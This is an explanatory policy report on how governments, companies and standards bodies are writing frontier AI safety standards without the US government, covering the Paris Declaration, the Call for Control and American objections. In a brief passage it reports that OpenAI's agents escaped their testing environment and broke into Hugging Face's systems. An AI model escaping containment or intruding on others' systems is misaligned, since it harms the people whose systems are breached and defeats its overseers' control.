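# International AI safety standards written without the United States government

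## What a frontier AI safety standard is and who writes one

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration promising a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models, backed by common technical standards. The signatories included the leaders of France, Canada and several other countries, and the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States government did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

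"Paris Declaration" is short for the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that trains such models is called a developer, or lab, and its home government is the one with legal authority over it because the company is based there. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government is their home government. President Trump rejects global regulation of AI and repeated that position ten days after the Paris meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Other governments are going ahead without the United States, the only government that could give most of the leading developers direct orders.

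### The parts of a standard

A frontier safety standard is a written, shared requirement or test method for finding and limiting severe risks from frontier models. It may be voluntary or backed by law. A complete standard specifies a risk, a test, a threshold and a required response.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, is an example (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The risk is that a model becomes skilled enough at hacking to threaten important computer systems. The test is a classified benchmarking process, which Trump told the security agencies to develop, in which testers score a model on a fixed set of tasks. The threshold is the level of skill at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides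 which models have reached it. The response is that the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and Trump wrote into the order that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing.

The test in this example measures what a model can do. An evaluation, meaning any structured test of a model, can also measure how the model behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

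Thresholds are the most disputed part of a standard. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a point, fixed in advance, above which a developer needs further safeguards. Among the kinds it distinguishes, a risk threshold concerns the probability and severity of harm, a capability threshold concerns what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate, and a red line marks a capability that no safeguard would make acceptable. A training compute threshold is the easiest to check because it depends only on how much computing power was used to train the model, but the surveyed experts widely agreed that nobody should use it alone to judge whether a risk is unacceptable.

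Aviation has risk thresholds that engineers can calculate. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to stay below one in a billion per hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that the British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, gives this example and several reasons to doubt that it transfers to AI. Frontier models are new and keep changing, people use them for almost anything, and there is little record of past accidents. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. The paper reports that many developers prefer capability thresholds for now, because they can check those with evaluations.

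The American order has all four parts but does not fully meet the definition, because outsiders cannot read all of it. The benchmark is classified, and although the voluntary framework around it was final in August 2026, the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A testing institute in Tokyo or London therefore could not apply the same threshold.

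### Principles, treaties and laws

A technical standard serves a different purpose from the other texts that AI diplomacy produces. Two companies can both say they follow the principle that advanced AI should be secure, yet do quite different things. A security standard would specify which attacks testers try, how long they keep trying, and what result counts as a failure.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and normally applies to companies only when one of those states turns it into national law. A law binds companies directly, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A standard binds nobody by itself, but it gains force when a legislature refers to it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a company publicly promises to follow it.

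A standard can combine these forms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, one of the laws covered in the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework. The Paris Declaration is a political promise to develop standards, and its signers set no common thresholds.

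### Where people write them

**Intergovernmental meetings** produce declarations, which leaders choose whether to sign, without a vote. Since 2024, company executives have often signed separate texts or, as in Paris, the same one. The list of signatories can change after publication. The first list for the Paris declaration, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups. A day later, the Dutch list had nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI missing. Google and Meta were on neither list. The text remains open to new endorsements, so the count may change.

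**Formal standards bodies** work more slowly and do vote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, whose members are national standards bodies. Each country has one member with one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit organization. Germany's member is also a private association, while China's is a government agency.

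The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, develops the American position on information technology standards. In June 2026, it invited companies, government, academics and civil society to help write a framework for managing the risks particular to frontier AI (ANSI, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). One of the project's public advocates is Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by frontier AI developers. If INCITS finishes the framework, ANSI can submit it to ISO and IEC as an American proposal without White House endorsement.

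**The evaluation network** is a group of government bodies that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and develops test methods, though some have since replaced "safety" in their names with "security" or another word. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States but not China.

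The members publish what they can agree on. In July 2026, they completed their first best-practice guide at a meeting in Seoul that industry and civil society also attended. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British institute AISI, summarizes it. The guide is for third-party evaluators, testers who work for neither the developer nor, usually, the state. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the question, how to keep settings and scoring comparable between laboratories, and what to log. It also covers capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate what the model can do. Of the four parts of a standard, the guide supplies the test, but someone else still has to write the threshold and the response.

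**European rule-making** centers on the EU AI Act, and a company can show that it complies with the Act in two ways. One is to follow the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. A developer from any country can sign it, and those that decline must show by other means that they meet their duties. The other is to follow standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, whose members are also national standards bodies. When the Commission accepts one of these standards and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. ANSI has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, but American companies with European subsidiaries can send engineers to the national committees that have one.

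A company writes its own **safety framework** and can revise it without an outside vote. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all published frameworks with thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk unacceptable. Developers have tended to choose the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. In practice, much of the other work on standards builds on these frameworks. The signers in Paris agreed to build "on existing frameworks", and California's law makes a company's own framework enforceable.

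### Absent governments and present companies

A country's companies, engineers and private standards bodies can help write a standard even when its government does not. The debate about standards without the United States depends on this distinction, which the phrase "the Americans" can obscure.

In Paris the American government stayed out, but three of the largest American developers signed. The government has no vote of its own at ISO and IEC, although its officials can join the American committees like anyone else. It is a full member of the evaluation network, where it is represented by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*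 (2026), NIST credits CAISI with founding the network and promises that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The best-practice guide from Seoul builds on a NIST document. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), NIST also runs a domestic consortium of outside organizations with a task group on a "zero draft" for AI testing, an early text for standards bodies to work from. Washington's refusal therefore applies to global governance and certain political texts, but not to every committee that writes test methods.

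Engineers who help write a standard know things about the models that few people outside the developers know. A chief executive can commit only one company, and only for as long as its leadership wishes. A private standards body can vote on a text and publish it but cannot punish anyone for ignoring it. Governments can pass laws that bind even the companies that would rather not sign.

### Why the home government matters

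The US government's most obvious advantage is its legal authority over developers in the United States. Another government can set conditions for models sold in its own market, as the European Union does, but it has less control over a model that a developer trains in the United States and uses only inside the company. The US government could order an inspection or a halt in such a case, but it has chosen milder measures. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Under it, each company would adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. Google and Meta, which were absent from the Paris lists, signed this accord. American states also have authority over the developers,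 and California has used it, but in December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An evaluator testing whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon or break into a power grid should know what such people try and where they get stuck, and much of that knowledge is classified. Other governments have their own intelligence services and weapons experts, so a standard written without Washington would lose only some of this knowledge. Secrecy can also make outside review difficult. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and judges models against it, with no outside party in a position to catch mistakes.

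The United States controls exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run frontier models. It can set its own conditions for access, so governments that depend on these chips have a reason to avoid disputes with it over AI rules.

### Quality, uptake and legitimacy

Whether other governments can do without all this comes down to three questions.

*Technical quality* is how well a standard measures and reduces the risk it covers, and whether it keeps up with new models. A developer can honestly pass a poor test and still release a dangerous model. Quality depends on access to the models and to people who understand them, so the US government's absence could hurt most here, unless developers provide that access themselves.

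*Uptake* is the degree to which developers change what they do because of a standard. Signing is weak evidence of uptake, since a company may sign because the text describes what it already does. A company may also follow a standard it never signed. This can happen through the Brussels effect, in which one large market's rules spread abroad because firms find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run a separate version for each market.

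*Legitimacy* is the grounds on which those affected accept a standard: who took part, how they decided, and what the standard achieves. It matters more for a threshold than for a purely technical document, because a threshold decides how safe is safe enough, and no measurement can settle that. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society about thresholds. The experts generally agreed that neither AI companies alone nor governments alone should set them. They also worried about conflicts of interest, since a company that judges its own model has a reason to find the risk below the threshold. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and Schuett and colleagues concede that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. But the worry is familiar to scholars of regulation, who use the term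 *capture* for the bending of a rule-making process to serve the firms it is meant to govern. Capture can happen without bad faith, because a committee open to everyone can still fill up with company staff, who know the models and whose employers pay for their time.

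## The US government's case against global standards

The Trump administration's main objection is that rules for AI should come from national governments, and that no international body should have authority over American companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made this case to the UN Security Council in September 2025 and September 2026, and to an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

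In his first speech to the UN Security Council, Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also warned that broad overregulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He listed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as an "ideological fixation" alongside social equity and climate change. The Lexington Institute's sympathetic commentary, *Kratsios On AI*, described the speech as respectful but firm notice that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

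### Adoption, rivals and American leadership

Kratsios gave the fullest version of the argument in his New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He regards slow adoption as the main obstacle to the benefits of AI, and he worries that the world could abandon AI out of fear, as he thinks it did nuclear power. He said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not explain how, but the usual reasoning is that a large company can afford to comply with regulation and a start-up cannot.

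That reasoning is weaker for frontier standards than for AI regulation in general, because a standard can exempt everyone except the few companies that train the most capable models. Trump's own Executive Order 14409 covers only those models. Kratsios also said that a lack of public trust and a lack of regulatory certainty hold back adoption in the United States, and clear rules could help with both. He accepts this, but he wants "use-case and sector-specific regulation" written in the United States. Under that approach, the medical device regulator would oversee AI in medical devices, but it is less clear who would be responsible for a general-purpose model that can help an attacker break into any computer.

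The argument about rivals comes from *America's AI Action Plan*, which the administration released in July 2025. Its third part, on international diplomacy and security, includes a section on countering Chinese influence in governance bodies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes the administration's complaint that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct that clash with American values. The administration also said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The concern is reasonable, since a technical standard can contain a political choice. For example, a standard for camera systems that included a field for a person's ethnicity would make it easier for police to track minorities.

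But a government that worries about Chinese influence in a committee has a reason to attend it. The administration drew the same conclusion in the plan, which recommended that the United States "leverage" its position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for its own approach. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* describes this passage as the crux of the rivalry with China. Staying away also puts the United States at a growing disadvantage. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai.

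The administration also believes that American companies can set norms by winning customers. In the plan, it wrote that the United States must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". In New Delhi, Kratsios called American AI the "gold standard" and said that a billion people use the leading American platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. A ministry that builds its services on an American model also gets the safeguards the developer chose. This resembles the Brussels effect, except that the norms spread through the product and no legislature has to vote on them.

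Kratsios's figure also supports the case for global standards, because if most users live abroad, leaving the rules to Washington and the companies gives most of the people affected no say in them. He answers that each country can buy American technology, govern its use locally, and keep its data and infrastructure under its own control. A government can regulate how its hospitals use a model, but that does not let it see whether the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities or what the company does with a stronger model it has not released.

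On 1 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, left more room for cooperation. Nextgov reports that he called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The administration had not decided how far to take this. At the Security Council in September, Kratsios allowed for international dialogue but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

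### Texts the United States refused

The refusals began at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vice President JD Vance warned there against "excessive regulation", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In February 2026, the administration withheld its backing from the second International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Fear of centralized control does not explain this refusal well, because the report sets no rules.

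The US government also did not join the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" or the later Paris Declaration, whose signers listed the Call among the groundwork for their text.

The declaration would not have placed the United States under an international regulator. According to the text published by Government.nl, the signers commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. Washington could have signed and named CAISI or the NSA as its authority. Other passages would have been harder for it to accept, because they concern domestic law. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognize a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation,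 according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The administration's reluctance to regulate at home therefore explains this refusal better than its defense of sovereignty does. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, as Stanciuc reported.

### Where the United States still takes part

The New Delhi summit at which Kratsios rejected global governance ended with a statement calling for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026) counts 86 signatory countries, including the United States and China. The statement contains no binding commitments, but the Paris Declaration has no penalties either, so the lack of enforcement cannot explain why the United States accepted only one of them. The New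 Delhi statement is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI and promotes voluntary initiatives such as research cooperation, while the Paris text is about tests, incident reports and compliance.

The United States also attended the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, which Kratsios had criticized in New Delhi for an "atmosphere of fear". It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from his office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

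CAISI handles the US government's technical work on frontier models, and its role has changed several times. As the US AI Safety Institute, it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In 2025, the Commerce Department removed "safety" from its name. It no longer leads the evaluation network, but in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the lead on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks and infrastructure. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role.

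Tanner and colleagues point out that the order's only stated purpose for the access of up to 30 days is to identify which models the order covers. They also find it unclear whether this access will feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. This matters to other countries because CAISI can share methods with its partners in the evaluation network, as it did for the Seoul guide, while the NSA's benchmark is classified. Foreign institutes are likely to learn less from American testing if more of it moves to the intelligence agencies.

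Before Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly cut the planned access period from 90 days to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

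American officials are willing to write standards when they choose the setting. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative for AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He described the standards as "industry-led, open, and secure", but he rejects a public international body with authority over them.

The largest American-led grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of semiconductors, rare earths and other inputs to AI. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI. Members need not share the US government's view of safety rules. The Netherlands, for example, signed the Paris Declaration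 in November, five months after joining Pax Silica.

The administration and China have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation listed "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the developments around the General Assembly in September. AI had been at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Such a deal is easier for Washington to accept because it involves no supranational body. It still needs a shared definition of which incidents each side must report, so it includes a threshold and a required response, two of the four parts of a standard.

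### The June 2026 restrictions

The administration has shown that it will intervene directly when a model worries it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies early access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. On 12 June, the administration issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by American companies, from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Trump had signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing ten days earlier. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the day after the directive.

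On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government would let it release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and by 1 July anyone in the world could use Fable 5, which Anthropic says has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Rasser (2026) counted 18 days in which two of the country's most capable models "went dark worldwide" in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at first, reportedly at the government's request.

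The episode supports one part of the American argument. A national government saw a security risk and acted within days, and it is hard to imagine an international committee doing so. But the administration went straight to a ban by nationality, and a published standard would have given other developers a public threshold for judging when to expect the same treatment. Rasser's title describes what was missing, a set of measures between inaction and a shutdown.

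Other governments learned that Washington can cut off their access to American models without notice. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Chatham House argues that restrictions on foreign access, which also affect safety institutes outside the United States, weaken the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis. Foreign institutes cannot test models they cannot access, however good their methods are. Chatham House adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

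Kratsios had told his audience in New Delhi that American companies would build AI infrastructure for partner countries, and said of it, "it's yours". The restrictions gave his listeners a reason to doubt this. Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the summit briefing, argued in a July essay that what he called an embargo had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

The administration also uses its purchasing power to put pressure on developers. A national security memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Earlier in the year, the Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation no American company had received before, and the two were still in court over it in July. A developer that adopts a foreign safety standard with limits on military use would have to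 consider how the US government might respond.

### Customers, partners and Chinese alternatives

Critics of the strategy tend to accept that American technology gives Washington influence but doubt that the administration is using that influence well. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that Chinese companies offer strong open models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run. A country worried about its sovereignty may prefer one of these to a contract with an American provider. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the aim of countering China in governance bodies but objects that the administration treats partners mostly as potential customers or obstacles. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) observed that Washington was offering sovereignty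 "on its terms" while many countries were trying to depend less on the United States.

American technical leadership does not guarantee that companies will use American models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company based partly in New York that hosts open AI models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council in September that the company had relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Chronicle.lu.

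The United States looked isolated that week in its opposition to global controls on AI. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). At the Security Council, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments to cooperate, while the American delegation rejected international controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

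Other evidence suggests that the administration is less isolated than this. The joint statement at the Pax Silica summit drew 35 signatures, compared with nine governments for the Paris Declaration. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the UN collected before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that want to build and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore want what Kratsios is offering. This doesn't show that they support his view of standards, though, since a government can want both American data centers and common safety tests.

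The weaker part of the American case may be the country's own record of governing AI. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing and of how the United States governs new risks. The claim that American leadership will set good norms assumes that someone in the United States is setting them. When Trump relies on voluntary access, voluntary audits and occasional emergency orders, the norms that spread abroad are mostly those each developer chooses for itself.

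### November and December 2026

The American position on standards did not change in the months after the Security Council meeting, and most of the news was about what to call AI. Trump had told the General Assembly that official documents should call it "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). On 29 September, the same day as the voluntary accord with the AI companies, he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). In October, he called people who still used the old term "the enemy".

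Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, explains that the order binds only federal agencies and that the courts limit how far a president can pressure companies or the media. On 29 November, Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) reported that Trump planned to go further, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the report needs better confirmation. The immediate effect on standards is a nuisance because American agencies now use a different name from the committees they sit on, and many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans.

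A new Pax Silica declaration in mid-November, days after the Paris meeting, had more practical weight. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes five working groups to protect strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, with no immediate trade restrictions. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, counts eight partners rather than nine and says they want to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks linked to China. Within a week of staying out of the Paris text, the administration was willing to set up joint technical work with other governments on the security of AI supply chains.

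## The case for writing standards without Washington

In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms manufacturers. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three defense companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, a research team leader at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

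Governments had other warnings that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The same day, Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Paris Declaration followed seven weeks later.

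### Why these governments are not waiting

The Paris Declaration states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". A model trained in California can help an attacker in a second country shut down a hospital in a third. In November, the British government was investigating an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

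Cross-border risk is a good reason to have common rules, but it does not show that rules written without the United States would work. If anything, it is a reason to include the United States, since American developers build most of the frontier models. The governments going ahead therefore also need an argument about what happens if they wait.

The argument for writing standards without Washington is that requiring its participation would give it a veto. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 27 countries, including the United States, and the European Union agreed to work toward shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, with proposals due before the French summit in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. By the time leaders met in Paris, Trump was back in office, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. If the other countries had made American participation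 a condition, an American election would have decided whether the work continued, and the next election could decide it again.

Including everyone can also weaken an agreement. The New Delhi statement won both American and Chinese signatures partly because it contains no tests or compliance duties. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is even more pessimistic about universal agreement, because the United States and China currently put national advantage ahead of cooperation while middle powers struggle to close a widening gap in AI capacity. On that view, it is better to work with a smaller group that can agree on something.

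The last argument is commercial. Most users of the leading American platforms live abroad, as Kratsios pointed out, so developers need foreign governments to let them sell and foreign customers to trust what they buy. The signers in Paris wrote that independent evaluation would build trust and "enable wider adoption", and that clearer liability rules would give companies legal certainty.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, which fits this argument, although a company may also sign because a text requires little of it. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, wants governments to use their markets much more aggressively and shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Neither the Call nor the Declaration contains such a threat. A country that relies on American models would also struggle to carry one out,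 and in June the EU lost access to one of those models because of a decision made in Washington.

### A text to join later

Supporters of going ahead can also say that they are not excluding anyone. Stubb's office published the Call with a note that leaders of other countries can still endorse it, and the Canadian government wrote the same about the Declaration. The Call had the support of 20 countries at launch and about 30 by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The Declaration went from six governments to nine in a day.

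The United States could easily join later because neither text is a treaty. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but can sign a declaration without it. Technical standards are easier still, since an agency can adopt a test method without signing anything. CAISI already works on such methods with its partners in the evaluation network. A future administration could adopt thresholds and tests that other countries had already tried.

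After a serious incident, the present administration might also adopt standards written without it. Chatham House recommends that states and companies prepare now for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to turn it into coordination. The Trump administration's ban by nationality in June 2026 suggests why preparation matters. A ready standard with a proportionate response would have given the administration another option, whoever had written the standard.

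This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin so far. The governments that joined late were mostly sympathetic from the start, and no government that objected to the whole idea has yet joined. France, Japan and the United Kingdom were missing from the Call at its launch, but all three already belonged to the evaluation network and had hosted AI summits or led similar initiatives.

A country asked to join later may also refuse to accept something in the text, and Washington could well object to the Call's idea of an international institution. Safety tests go out of date quickly too. A benchmark that separates dangerous models from harmless ones in 2026 may be useless two years later because every new model passes it, so someone would have to keep revising the text while waiting for the United States to join.

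### The Call for Control, clause by clause

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is about a page long, leaders state that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and that countries should manage its risks without widening the gap in access to its benefits. They then make three requests, each to a different audience.

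They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators sufficient access to assess the risks. An outsider could check whether a developer tested a model before releasing it and whether it let independent evaluators in. Whether their access was "sufficient" is harder to judge. Evaluators can use the public version of a model to see whether it refuses dangerous requests, but to find out the most it can do, they may need a version without safeguards and several weeks to work on it.

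The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because only a law can make a test mandatory, and the leaders did not ask each other to pass one. The request also applies only to deployment, so a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research could argue that it has not deployed the model.

The second request is for governments and regional organizations to continue developing and coordinating common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Incident reporting is specific enough to check in principle, but the leaders did not define a serious incident or name a body to receive the reports. The request to "further develop and coordinate" standards is too loose to check, because almost any meeting of the evaluation network would count.

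The Call's third request is that UN members use their existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" a new institution. This is the most ambitious part of the Call but also the most weakly worded, since a government could satisfy it by commissioning a study. The leaders were more precise about what the institution should be able to do: set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

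The power to convene states is modest, but it would be a required response, which most AI texts lack. It would only work if governments had already agreed on the thresholds and on the tests for whether a model has crossed one. It would also depend on someone reporting the crossing to the institution. For an American model, that would have to be the developer or perhaps the NSA, since they would know first.

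In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026).

The official list at launch has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland has two names because both its president and its prime minister signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. However, Aguirre counted 22 countries, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day later. Stanciuc also listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India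 as AI powers that had not signed.

### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. Their declaration is longer than the Call and has three commitments: a common evaluation framework, accountability with independent evaluation, and information sharing on incidents. Some promises are firmer than others, since the signers "commit" to some things and only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

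The table goes through the main clauses in the version that Government.nl published.

| Clause | What an outsider could check | What the signers left open |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management, with common technical standards | Whether they publish one | Who writes it, and by when |
| Evaluation findings in a standardized format, and a public repository | Whether the repository exists and what it contains | Which findings are too sensitive to publish |
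| Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize | Compliance, in countries with such standards | What applies in countries without them |
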